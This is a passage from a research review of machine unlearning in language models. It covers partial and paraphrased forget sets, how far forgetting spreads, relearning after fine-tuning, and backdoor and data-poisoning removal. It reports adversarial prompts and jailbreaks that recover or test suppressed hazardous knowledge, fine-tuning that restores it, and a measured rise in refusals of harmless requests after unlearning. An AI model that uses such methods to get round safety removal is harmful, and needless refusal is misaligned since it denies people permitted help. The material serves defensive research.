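Unlearning with 10% of the articles reduced verbatim memorization almost exactly to the retrained model's level. Privacy leakage stayed where it had been before unlearning, so an attacker could still tell that the articles had been in the training data. This result might be acceptable to a copyright holder worried about recitation, but it would not satisfy a privacy request. Unlearning with the full set didn't solve the leakage problem either, since it pushed leakage just as far in the other direction.

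Training length may explain part of this pattern. Pal and colleagues made five passes through the 10% subset and twelve through the 5% subset, so they trained slightly longer on the smaller subset. Leakage was also very unstable. When they chose the articles with GraNd, it was −99.7 for the 10% subset and −1.9 for the 5% subset. These results don't support a general claim that a small part of a forget set can replace the whole.

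### Unlearning with keywords alone

To find out why so few articles were enough, Pal and colleagues shortened the articles themselves. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to pick out every word related to chemistry, biology or disease, then deleted all the others, leaving the chosen words in their original order. They ran RMU on this forget set for 300 passes.

The keywords alone produced most of the forgetting that the complete articles did. When the researchers gave the model the start of a biology passage, it continued with nonsense such as long runs of "were" and "and". Wang and colleagues later reported a similar result for keywords taken from masked and rewritten texts.

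This fits the masking results, since random gaps break up every sentence and leave roughly a bag of technical terms. It also fits how RMU works, because it can push "anthrax" towards its meaningless target whether the word appears in a list or in a sentence about vaccines. The model may then break down whenever enough biological vocabulary appears, including in a WMDP question. Pal and colleagues conclude that the keyword result suggests the benchmark tasks or the ways researchers evaluate them are surprisingly simple.

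Vocabulary can't be the full explanation, however. A random 5% of the articles contained only about 14% of the distinct keywords in the full set. Pal and colleagues suggest that small subsets work because their share of the keywords is larger than their share of the documents, in this case nearly three times as large. But this is true of any small sample of text, because common words turn up everywhere. The other 86% of the keywords never appeared in the texts used for unlearning, and forgetting was still as strong as with the full set. Either the missing keywords hardly mattered for the test, or the effect spread to words the model hadn't seen during unlearning.

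### Does a small forget set produce the same kind of model?

Two models can have the same score for different reasons, so Pal and colleagues compared them in other ways. They began by mixing the weights of a model unlearned with a subset, θ_cu, and a model unlearned with the full set, θ_fu:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{cu} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{fu}$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the full-set model to the subset model. If training had led to two unrelated solutions, the mixtures in between would usually perform worse than either end. On WMDP, forget accuracy stayed almost constant along the line, especially for the 5% and 10% subsets. Pal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models are alike, but it is probably weaker, because both runs were short and started from the same weights, and RMU changes only a few layers.

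The next comparison used adversarial prompts. The attack searches for a string of text that, when placed before a question, makes the model reveal what it seemed to have forgotten. After RMU in biology, it raised forget accuracy by about 20 points whichever forget set had been used:

| Forget set | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.5% | 52.3% |
| Random 10% | 27.6% | 46.6% |
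| Random 5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |

Unlearning with the small subsets was no more vulnerable to the attack than unlearning with the full set. But in all three cases the attack restored more than half of the accuracy that unlearning had removed, which means much of the knowledge was still in the model.

Later fine-tuning did reveal a difference. Pal and colleagues took models unlearned with NPO and trained them on up to 600 school maths problems or news stories. Some of the hazardous knowledge came back, though neither dataset is related to it. In some cases, most clearly when they trained the biology models on maths, it came back faster and further in models unlearned with a small subset than in those unlearned with the full set. They suggest this is because 600 new examples can overpower the effect of a few dozen forget texts. Both groups of models had received the same number of unlearning updates,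 so if this explanation is right, the variety of the forget texts matters as well as the amount of training.

This kind of relearning is a sign of incomplete removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that harmless fine-tuning should not restore the target in a model retrained without the forget set, but unlearned models tend to recover it. The paper identifies similar sentence structure as an overlooked cause, which may be why text on an unrelated subject can restore forgotten knowledge.

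Forgotten knowledge can return after fine-tuning even when the forget set is complete. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) unlearned a deduplicated version of WMDP in full, fine-tuned the model on 80% of the forgotten material, and tested it on the other 20%. With RMU and an added technique meant to make forgetting more durable, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 28.0% to 50.5%. A different combination of techniques held the rise in biology to 3.6 points. The choice of method therefore seems to matter a great deal.

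### Are the benchmarks too repetitive?

Pal and colleagues suspect that small subsets work because the texts in a benchmark's forget set are closely related. Many of WMDP's papers cover the same organisms and techniques, so if one is dropped, the others still contain most of its content. They predict that the effect would shrink considerably if the examples were independent.

The explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate it. A direct test would compare forget sets of equal size that differ only in how much their texts overlap. Without that test, the results could also mean that RMU and NPO disrupt the whole subject, so that even quite different documents could substitute for one another. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, also argue that existing benchmarks measure unlearning unreliably. Methods improved substantially when trained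 on a corpus built to separate what the model should forget from what it should keep, which suggests that the data matters as much as the algorithm.

### Later tests of the effect

Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) come closest to confirming this in *GRACE*. They mixed 100 Harry Potter texts into about 15,000 general instructions with answers, and 200 WMDP biology questions into 20,000 medical ones. They fine-tuned models on these mixtures, then set aside 10 or 20 of the target texts as examples and used three retrieval methods to look for the rest. The methods found between 16% and 88% of them. In the worst case, a forget set of 100 texts contained 24 correct ones and 76 unrelated to the request.

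Despite this, forgetting hardly varied. For each of four unlearning methods, the average forget quality, scored from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.012 between retrieval methods. Unlike TOFU's measure of the same name, this score is based on how little of the correct answer the model still produces. Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that the unlearning algorithm largely determines forgetting, while the choice of data has more effect on utility.

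However, all the averages lay between 0.95 and 1.00, so there was almost no room for a difference to appear. A model that produces gibberish would also score close to 1, and some of the unlearned models had very low utility. When Bushipaka and colleagues had another language model grade the answers, they did find significant differences between the retrieval methods in how much forgotten material leaked. Their study shows that a forget set full of irrelevant texts can still suppress the target answers, but not that the removal was equally thorough.

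Other experiments found that size or selection does matter. *RapidUn* (2025) compared forget sets of 10, 20, 40 and 80 examples for removing an unwanted behaviour that certain triggers set off, and every method improved with more examples. The researchers kept all other training settings the same, so the smaller sets may have needed more passes, as they did on WMDP.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), including supporting facts connected to the target raised the forgetting score for all five methods, by between 0.033 and 0.167. NPO with a retain loss gained the most, from 0.716 to 0.883. Training length can't explain the gains, because every method received 236 forget examples and five passes, and only the choice of examples varied. In every case, the model also lost more of the nearby knowledge it should have kept. The choice of examples may matter more here than on WMDP because the goal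 is to remove particular facts, which the model might reconstruct from others, rather than to suppress a whole subject.

Newatia, Nguyen and Cooper (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, designed a method that uses auxiliary information when much of the forget set is not directly available. The method worked for correcting a model trained on corrupted data when only 10% of the corrupted examples were identified.

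### When the missing documents are copies

Redundancy can also make unlearning harder. If the training data contains many versions of a text and the forget set includes only one, the others may keep its content in the model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, built a question-and-answer dataset with 50 paraphrases of each target. They fine-tuned small language models on all of it and then unlearned only the target. The target is one example out of 51, or about 2%, which is within the range that was enough for RMU on WMDP.

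Xu and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods and scored the models' answers to the paraphrased questions by their overlap with the correct answers. For all but one method, the scores stayed above those of a model that had never seen the material, and the researchers judged that unlearning had minimal impact on the paraphrases. The remaining method damaged the model so badly that it could no longer give a basic answer. Training on the paraphrases also made the target itself harder to remove. After unlearning, models trained on both could usually reproduce more of the target answer than models trained on the target alone.

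The retain set is a likely reason for the contrast with WMDP. WMDP uses unrelated Wikipedia articles, so the retain loss does not protect the hazardous material. Six of the eight methods that Xu and colleagues tested also trained the model to preserve its behaviour on the remaining data, which by the paper's definition includes the paraphrases. The retain loss would have protected the content that the forget loss was meant to remove.

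The same thing could happen in practice if a developer misses some copies of a document and then draws the retain set from the original training data. This is a real danger for songs and books, where Jha and colleagues found that the choice of forget data determines both what unlearning can remove and what else it damages. It matters less for the omissions that Kim and colleagues study, such as a phone number missing from a list of someone's personal details, because in those cases the forget set contains no version of the fact.

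## Does forgetting reach facts the forget set leaves out?

A forget set that omits one fact about a person may still list many others, and the omission wouldn't matter if unlearning those also removed the missing fact. But in September 2026, Kim and colleagues found that forgetting barely spread from one fact about a person to another. Forgetting does spread between harmful answers, and sometimes between examples of corrupted data. The WMDP results give some reason to think it can also spread within a subject, since unlearning just 5% of the articles erased about as much biology knowledge as unlearning all of them.

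### Separating what the model knows from what the request lists

To control what the model knew, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU's invented authors and chose 20 of the 200 as targets. From each target's 20 question-answer pairs they took 15, which they divided into three groups of five:

| Group | Did the model learn it? | Does the request list it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requested facts | Yes | Yes |
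| Omitted facts | Yes | No |
| Never-learned facts | No | Yes |

Each group therefore had 100 pairs across the 20 authors. The model also learned every pair about the other 180 authors, and these retained facts show how much general damage unlearning does.

The researchers then ran gradient ascent (GA) with two forget sets. One contained only the requested facts, a case they call "under unlearning". The other also included the facts the model had never learned, a case they call "out-of-knowledge unlearning".

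### How unlearning one fact changes another

Kim and colleagues used gradients to estimate how far each update reaches. For a set of question-answer pairs D, let L_D(θ) be the average negative log-probability of the correct answers, which rises as the model forgets them. The gradient g_D has one number for each weight in the model, giving the rate at which this loss rises as the weight increases. A step of GA on a forget set F moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on F most steeply:

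$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor approximation gives the new loss on any other set D:

$$\mathcal{L}_D(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_D(\theta) + \langle \theta' - \theta,\; g_D\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. Because θ′ − θ equals η g_F, the change in the loss is

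$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, the forget set's gradient is (3, 1), and the learning rate is 0.01. A second fact with gradient (2, 1) has an inner product of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 with the forget set, so the unlearning update raises its loss by about 0.07. A third fact with gradient (1, −3) has an inner product of zero, so the same update leaves its loss almost unchanged. Forgetting spreads from one fact to another only if they depend on the same weights in a similar way, which two facts about the same person may not do.

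GA also damages the model in general, so a rise in the loss on the omitted facts could come from that damage alone. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rise in the loss on the retained facts. They did this first for the requested facts, which gives the targeted forgetting effect:

$$E_{tf} = \Delta\mathcal{L}(\text{requested}) - \Delta\mathcal{L}(\text{retained}) \approx \eta\left(\lVert g_{req}\rVert^2 - \langle g_{req}, g_{ret}\rangle\right)$$

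The same subtraction for the omitted facts gives the entity generalization effect:

$$E_{eg} = \Delta\mathcal{L}(\text{omitted}) - \Delta\mathcal{L}(\text{retained}) \approx \eta\left(\langle g_{req}, g_{om}\rangle - \langle g_{req}, g_{ret}\rangle\right)$$

If unlearning some facts about an author weakened the others, E_eg would be clearly positive. In the experiment, E_eg stayed near zero while E_tf rose sharply. The approximation describes only one step, so the researchers recalculated it at every step and also tested the model's answers directly.

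### Omitted facts suffer only the general damage

The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers, before unlearning and after 60 steps with each forget set.

| Facts | Before | Requested facts only | Requested and never-learned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retained (other authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

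When the forget set contained only the requested facts, the probability of the omitted facts fell by 0.37. General damage, rather than forgetting that spread from the requested facts, explains about nine tenths of this drop, because the probability of the retained facts, which concern entirely different authors, fell by 0.34. The ROUGE-L scores for the model's answers are also nearly equal for omitted (0.63) and retained facts (0.64), and lower for requested ones (0.42).

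TOFU may understate how much forgetting spreads in practice. The model learned these invented facts from separate question-answer pairs, but it might learn about a real person from many documents that mention several facts together. The experiment also used only five requested facts per author. Kim and colleagues repeated the gradient measurements on three larger forget sets and again found an entity generalization effect close to zero, but these sets were also about TOFU authors.

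Some evidence suggests that the problem isn't limited to GA. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites research by Ma and colleagues (2025) on methods meant to remove everything a model knows about an entity, such as a person. Many of them still behaved like methods for removing particular examples, and their results depended heavily on the quality of the forget set.

An omitted fact can also undo the removal of a requested one. Suppose unlearning removes a woman's year of birth from a model but leaves the fact that she was 30 when she married in 1995. The model can still infer her year of birth. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* uses the term deep unlearning for the stricter goal of making a fact impossible to infer from what the model retains. A request that lists only the sensitive fact would probably not achieve this.

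### Why "forgetting" an unknown fact does harm

Adding the never-learned facts to the forget set hardly changed the probability of the requested facts, which ended at 0.29 instead of 0.31, but the retained facts ended at 0.41 instead of 0.66. The retained facts were also less probable when the two runs had forgotten similar amounts. After 48 steps, the requested facts were at 0.35 with the added facts and 0.33 without them, while the retained facts were at 0.44 and 0.67.

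The gradients show where the extra damage comes from. The second forget set contains equal numbers of requested and never-learned facts, so its gradient is the average of theirs, and the change in the loss on the retained facts splits into two parts:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_F(\text{retained}) \approx \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{req}, g_{ret}\rangle + \frac{\eta}{2}\langle g_{nev}, g_{ret}\rangle$$

Kim and colleagues found that the second part was much larger than the first throughout the run. They argue that this happens because the gradient of a memorized fact mostly affects weights specific to that fact, while a never-learned fact has no such weights. For example, the forget set might include the statement that an author's mother was a nurse. A model that never learned this still gives the sentence some probability, because it has learned how people write about authors' families and that nursing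 is a common job. GA can lower that probability only by weakening this general knowledge, which the model also uses to answer questions about everyone else.

The size of the updates may make this worse. In the simple classifier described earlier, each GA update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer. A memorized answer with p = 0.995 would start with a factor of 0.005, and an unknown one with p = 0.1 would start with a factor of 0.9. The unknown facts could therefore dominate the first updates.

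Kim and colleagues blame the mismatch in the forget set, not the unlearning algorithm, but their gradient analysis covers only gradient ascent (GA) without a retain loss. That method is already indiscriminate. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025), plain GA on text about real people and things lowered accuracy on target and non-target facts together. A retain loss would counter the damage directly. Negative preference optimization (NPO) should also limit it, because its updates shrink as an answer becomes less likely than it was originally. But NPO wouldn't prevent the damage entirely, since it weights every example equally at the first step, whether or not the model knows the fact.

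The amount of harm also depends on the measure. After 60 steps, ROUGE-L for the retained facts was 0.61 with the never-learned facts and 0.64 without them. The model became much less confident in the correct answers, but its written answers were only slightly worse.

The same uncertainty affects a later check, in which the researchers compared three forget sets that language models had written about TOFU authors:

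| Source of the forget set | Facts outside TOFU's own list | Rise in loss on retained facts | Probability of retained facts in the main GA runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall by a model | 91% | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| RWKU's procedure | 68% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 54% | 0.11 | 0.62 |

The loss rose most with the set that had the most unfamiliar facts, as the explanation predicts. But in the main GA experiments, the retained facts ended up with a lower probability under RWKU's procedure than under free recall. Their probability was lower still, at 0.33, with TOFU's own forget set, which contains only facts the model learned. Never-learned facts can do harm, but removing them from a forget set doesn't make GA safe.

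### When a developer finds only some of the bad data

Researchers had already faced a similar problem with corrupted training data. Someone may plant misleading examples, or annotators may mislabel some, and the developer usually finds only some of the bad examples after training. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, asked whether a developer can undo the harm using only the examples it has found. They tested image classifiers and assumed that the known examples were a random sample of the bad ones.

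In one experiment, they poisoned 500 training images, 1% of the total, by adding a small patch of white pixels to the corner of each and giving them all the same wrong label. The model learned a backdoor and gave that label to any image with the patch. They then assumed the developer had found some of the poisoned images, removed those, and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement if the developer had found less than 80% of the poisoned images, because the ones left in the training data taught the new model the same backdoor.

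The share of corrupted data that a developer must find depends on the kind of corruption. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog images in one dataset. The results of retraining improved steadily as the developer found more of the mislabelled images, with no threshold like the one for the backdoor.

Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks weights that are much more important to the known bad examples than to the other data, removed the backdoor when given only 10% of the poisoned images. But it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by almost nine points on a dataset with 10 classes and by about three points on one with 100 classes. It failed completely on the swapped labels. The researchers found that a few weights were far more important to the poisoned images than to the rest, while the confusion between classes caused by the swapped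 labels depended on weights spread more evenly through the model.

A small sample of the data to be forgotten can be enough to remove a backdoor but not facts about a person. This may be because every poisoned image trains the model on the same link between the patch and the wrong label, so even a few of them are enough to identify which weights to change. A person's address, by contrast, doesn't help locate where a model stores their phone number.

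Later methods need fewer known examples, at least for images. Newatia and colleagues' method worked with only 10% of the corrupted examples. It saves the gradient for the whole training set when training ends, then subtracts the gradient for the retained data to estimate the gradient for the data to be removed. Another method did better on a dataset with more classes but needed much more computation.

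The evidence from language models is mixed. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) poisoned 10% of the training data for text summarization models, traced the poisoned examples by their influence on the model, and applied GA to them. This restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average across nine models and six datasets. The detection step had a precision of 92.6%, so most of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but precision doesn't measure how much of the poison it missed. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", cites less encouraging results from Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), who found that existing methods often failed to remove the poisoned behaviour even when the forget sets contained only poisoned examples.

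### Harmful answers that the forget set doesn't contain

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported much stronger spread in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They took 200 harmful requests from a standard safety test and had the model unlearn a harmful answer to each of 100 of them. They used the other 100 to test whether the model would still comply, including with added jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's refusals.

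The table shows the percentage of responses that a classifier judged unsafe under ten hand-written jailbreaks. The last method combines an NPO-style loss with training to refuse.

| Method | Mistral, training requests | Mistral, new requests | Llama, training requests | Llama, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.2 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Refusal training only | 23.2 | 27.3 | 56.0 | 54.3 |
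| RMU | 9.7 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| NPO-style loss and refusal training | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Unlearning worked almost as well on the new requests as on those in the forget set. More frequent refusals can't fully explain this, because the version of representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) in these tests didn't include refusal training. The researchers also measured Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to the new requests. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. It was 1.71 before training, 1.74 after refusal training alone, and about 34,000 after RMU.

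Zhang, Yang and colleagues give two reasons why forgetting spreads beyond the forget set. First, harmful answers share many phrases and steps. Advice to use false identification and openings such as "Here's a plan", for instance, appeared in answers to both training and test requests. Second, the model's internal representations of harmful answers formed a cluster separate from those of harmless ones, so changing some of them could easily affect others in the cluster.

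This experiment didn't directly test the title's suggestion that unlearning theft could make a model forget how to build bombs. The 100 training requests already covered many kinds of harm, so the test requests were new questions about broadly familiar types of harm.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came closer to testing it. They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers of one type, such as requests for malware, and set the most important ones to zero unless ordinary tasks also needed them. They excluded any examples that overlapped with the type of harm they planned to test. For almost all pairs of harm types, zeroing the weights chosen for one type also substantially reduced harmful answers of the other. In their main experiments, they zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights,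 or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

But the models kept most of the underlying knowledge. They could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply, although some of the new answers looked harmful but contained nothing useful. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they couldn't separate it from the model's other abilities.

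These experiments delete weights instead of training on a forget set, so they don't prove that RMU or NPO works the same way. They do suggest that what spreads in the 2024 study is mainly a loss of the ability to produce harmful answers. This fits another result from that study, in which models unlearned with the NPO-style method still gave useful answers to at least 97% of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, such as the legal uses of a tool that also appeared in harmful answers. Someone who only wants a chatbot to stop giving dangerous instructions might accept this result. It would be less reassuring to a developer who releases the weights, because users could fine-tune the model themselves.

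Unlearning also spread to harmless requests. With the NPO-style method, Llama refused 29.6% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 4.0%. Unlearning worked less well on requests where the harm was subtle or depended on context. For example, a model asked to sort people's profiles by nationality can produce a biased result without using any of the phrases or steps it learned to avoid.

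### What the examples need to share

Forgetting can also spread between facts that share a subject. *RippleBench* tested this with 352,961 multiple-choice questions generated from Wikipedia articles at different distances from the topics in WMDP's biology test. For example, articles near anthrax cover its use as a weapon, while distant ones have nothing to do with biology. All eight unlearning methods lowered accuracy most on subjects close to the target, and the effect faded with distance for nearly all of them. RMU and one other method showed almost the same pattern in every model tested, which suggests that the choice of method largely determines how far forgetting spreads.

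Even so, accuracy fell much less on the closest subjects than on WMDP. Some of this gap may come from the new questions, because option C was correct in 44.1% of them and a model without any relevant knowledge would score well above 25% by always choosing it. But if much of the gap is real, a model could score near chance on WMDP and still retain a good deal of knowledge about closely related subjects.

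Forgetting therefore seems to spread to examples outside the forget set when the model relies on something common to all of them, such as the vocabulary of a field, a tendency to answer harmful requests or the link between a backdoor's trigger and its response. A developer can use a sample to suppress a subject or a type of answer. Separate facts about one person share little beyond a name, so a request to remove personal details needs to list each one.

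The studies also used different methods, which could account for part of the contrast. Kim and colleagues ran their gradient analysis with GA, which lowers the probability of particular answers. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations and might affect everything the model generates after a person's name. Running RMU on the same split of requested and omitted facts would show whether the limit comes from how models store personal facts or from how GA removes them.

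## Does a paraphrased forget set remove the original?

When a language model paraphrases a forget set, the wording changes, but the paraphrase may keep every fact. In experiments so far, unlearning with a paraphrase usually works about as well as unlearning with the original at stopping a model from reciting a text or answering questions about it. It may be less effective at hiding that the text was in the training data.

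### Results on the Harry Potter books

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for negative preference optimization (NPO) on the Harry Potter half of MUSE, after one pass through each version of the forget set. The fifth column shows each altered set's improvement in privacy leakage as a share of the clean set's improvement.

| Forget data | Verbatim memorization | Knowledge memorization | Privacy leakage | Share of clean improvement | Utility (retain set) |
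|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.80 | 59.4 | −57.5 | – | 66.9 |
| Clean | 0.00 | 1.2 | −42.1 | 100% | 57.2 |
| 30% masked | 0.05 | 0.3 | −49.4 | 53% | 55.3 |
| Rewritten | 0.06 | 0.0 | −53.4 | 26% | 50.7 |
| Rewritten with KGW | 0.12 | 1.0 | −53.5 | 26% | 56.9 |
| Rewritten with SynthID | 0.05 | 1.1 | −48.7 | 57% | 56.4 |

On both memorization measures, the paraphrases worked as well as the novels themselves. But a difference would barely show in these scores, because every forget set, including the clean one, pushed both far below the retrained model's 14.3 and 28.9. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, report that the gradient-based methods they compared also overshot on these books. Both memorization scores fell to zero, and utility was at most 52.7, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.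 A gentler run that stopped near the retrained model's scores would better test whether paraphrases remove less.

Privacy leakage does separate the forget sets. Zero is the goal, and the clean set moved leakage from −57.5 to −42.1. For the rewritten set, the share of that improvement is

$$\frac{-53.43 - (-57.50)}{-42.07 - (-57.50)} = \frac{4.07}{15.43} \approx 0.26$$

Wang and colleagues interpret the same figures more favourably, describing "strong suppression of privacy leakage" with minimal loss of utility for every version. But even the clean set covered only 27% of the distance to zero, and the rewritten set covered 7%. Utility fell by 9.7 points with clean data and 16.2 with rewritten data, which isn't minimal.

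### Is the rewriting to blame?

New wording alone doesn't easily explain the privacy result, because all three rewritten sets, including the watermarked ones, should then have done badly. The watermarked SynthID set achieved slightly more of the clean set's improvement than the masked set, which keeps the original wording wherever it isn't masked.

The utility results are similarly inconsistent. The plain rewrites lowered utility by 6.5 points more than clean data did, but the watermarked rewrites lowered it by less than one point more. Kim and colleagues' work on never-learned facts suggests that rewrites could do extra damage because the model hasn't memorized the new sentences, so making them less likely may weaken its general knowledge of language. But the same should apply to the watermarked rewrites, which did little extra damage.

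Chance could account for much of this, because Wang and colleagues report only one run per forget set, and Pal and colleagues found that leakage was very unstable on the news half of MUSE. All four altered sets did worse than the clean one, as expected if exact wording matters, but an unusually good run with the clean set would produce the same pattern. Repeating each run several times would help settle the question.

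### Why traces of the exact text might remain

A model can lose the ability to recite a book and still show signs of having seen it, because the two tests use the model differently. In the recitation test, the model writes its own continuation, so one different word can change the rest of the text. In a membership inference attack, the attacker supplies the real text and checks the probability the model assigns to each token.

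Suppose the original model gives the next word in a novel a probability of 0.9. Unlearning lowers this to 0.3 and raises another word to 0.4. If the model always picks the likeliest word, it now writes the wrong one and no longer recites the passage. But a model that never saw the novel might give the right word a probability of only 0.05. The attacker can still detect the difference between 0.3 and 0.05, and can look for a similar difference at every later word, because the attack always supplies the correct preceding text.

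Unlearning with a paraphrase could leave more of this trace. For example, "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father" can be paraphrased as "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry". NPO on the paraphrase makes "Richard" less likely after "The father of Reid Perry is". This may weaken the link between the two names, which the model also needs to answer a question about Reid's father. It does less to directly lower the probability of the original's phrasing, such as "as his father" at the end. In terms of the previous section's gradient analysis, the two sentences' gradients may overlap enough to weaken the fact but not enough to erase the wording.

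This explanation fits the results, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it. A direct test would measure the probability of the original's names and facts separately from that of its other words.

Stronger unlearning may not hide the trace. Turani and colleagues developed a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged but alters its activations when a question resembles the forget set, steering it away from the unwanted material. Before this intervention, five membership inference attacks on TOFU each had an AUC of about 1.00. Afterwards, four scored about 0.25, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the method had over-unlearned the forget examples. An attacker who knew about the defence could reverse the guesses and reach about 0.75.

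A paraphrased forget set may therefore stop a model from reciting a text, but it probably won't hide that the text was in the training data.

### Replacing each training sentence with a paraphrase

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, compared original and paraphrased forget sets more directly. They fine-tuned three language models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, such as their parents, birthplaces and jobs. They also fine-tuned one of the models on TOFU's invented authors. They then tried to remove some of the facts using one of three forget sets:

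- the exact sentences from training
- one new paraphrase of each fact
- several new paraphrases of each fact.

They used gradient ascent (GA) and a method called task vectors. The latter trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{unlearned} = \theta_{original} - \alpha\,(\theta_{overfit} - \theta_{original})$$

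A larger α gives stronger unlearning. The researchers tested the models with phrasings that appeared in neither training nor unlearning, and tracked how quickly the target facts and the retained facts became less likely as α increased. They summarized each result as the area under a curve. An area of 0.5 means that both groups of facts became less likely at the same rate, and a larger area means that the target facts did so faster.

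The table averages their results over both methods and the four combinations of model and dataset.

| Original training data | Exact training text | One new paraphrase | Several new paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing per fact | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Several phrasings per fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

A single paraphrase did at least as well on average as the exact text, and several paraphrases did slightly better. This makes sense because the test uses new phrasings, and a varied forget set makes the method less likely to suppress only one particular sentence. But the differences are small, and none of the forget sets was very selective.

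The advantage disappeared when the original training texts were short biographies that each covered many facts about one person, and only some of those facts had to be removed. For the 862-fact dataset, using the biographies themselves as the forget set gave an average score of 0.55. New sentences about the target facts scored only about 0.50, whether there was one paraphrase per fact or several, so unlearning with them removed the target facts no faster than the rest. The biographies did better for every model and method, even though they also contained facts that the model should keep.

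Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how the biographies interweave the target and retained facts. When they instead trained the models on biographies with a separate sentence for each fact, the paraphrases scored about 0.6. Requests to remove everything about a person also worked better than requests for scattered facts, but the original biographies still scored higher than the paraphrases (0.62 against about 0.55).

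Most real documents are more like the woven biographies than like lists of separate facts, so a developer should be cautious about reducing a letter to a few short statements and unlearning those. Rewriting the whole letter might work better because it would keep the facts in a similar context, but Wu and colleagues didn't test rewritten biographies as forget sets.

### When the model originally learned several phrasings

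The lower row of the table shows that facts were somewhat easier to remove if the model had learned them in three phrasings instead of one. Wu and colleagues report that training with several phrasings gave equal or better results in 44 of 48 comparisons. They counted each experiment twice, with and without adjusting the scores for how well the model knew the facts at the start. All four exceptions were in the adjusted scores, so the advantage is less consistent than the total suggests.

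A likely reason is that a model trained on one phrasing learns the wording more than the fact. On the 862-fact dataset, Llama-2-7B trained on one phrasing gave the missing part of a fact an average probability of 0.95 in the training sentence but 0.47 in a new phrasing. After training on three phrasings, the figures were 0.92 and 0.68. If several phrasings depend more on a shared representation of the fact, weakening that representation should affect all of them.

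Wu and colleagues suggest that developers add paraphrases to their fine-tuning data so that they can remove facts more easily later. The drawback is that, until someone asks for private information to be removed, the model is also better at revealing it in response to new questions.

The result also seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that training on paraphrases made a target harder to remove. But Xu and colleagues' forget set contained only one version of the target, and the retain loss usually protected the others. Wu and colleagues' exact-text forget set included every phrasing from training, and neither method they tested used a retain loss. Varied phrasing in the training data probably helps removal only if the retain set doesn't protect the other versions.

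### Adding paraphrases to the original

A developer who has the original forget set could add paraphrases to it instead of replacing it. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried this with 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials. They compared 60 passes through the original questions with 10 passes through a set that included five paraphrases of each. The amount of training is the same if the second set also keeps the original questions.

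In their test, a fact counted as forgotten only if the model failed every reworded version of the question. Their own method, JensUn, trains the model to answer "No idea".

| Method | Forget accuracy, originals only | Forget accuracy, with paraphrases | Retain accuracy, originals only | Retain accuracy, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 2% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14.1% | 44.8% |
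| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45.4% | 50.4% |
| RMU | 19% | 12% | 59.4% | 59.1% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

Before unlearning, forget accuracy was 76% and retain accuracy was 60.1%. Adding paraphrases made little difference to forgetting. For the first three methods, forget accuracy was two or three questions out of 100 higher with paraphrases than without. For representation misdirection unlearning (RMU), it was seven questions lower, but probably because the learning rate was different. In a separate search over learning rates, Singh and colleagues also got 12% with RMU at a higher rate without paraphrases, and the MMLU score of 49.6% matched the run with paraphrases.

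The clearest benefit was to NPO's retain accuracy, which was more than 30 points higher with paraphrases. Singh and colleagues also paraphrased the retain set, so the gain may have come from better protection of the retained facts rather than from the paraphrased forget set.

The format of the data makes the small effect on forgetting less surprising. The paraphrases changed the questions but not the name, date or place that the method was meant to suppress. Paraphrasing a novel or a letter changes the text whose probability the method lowers, so adding paraphrases could have a larger effect there.

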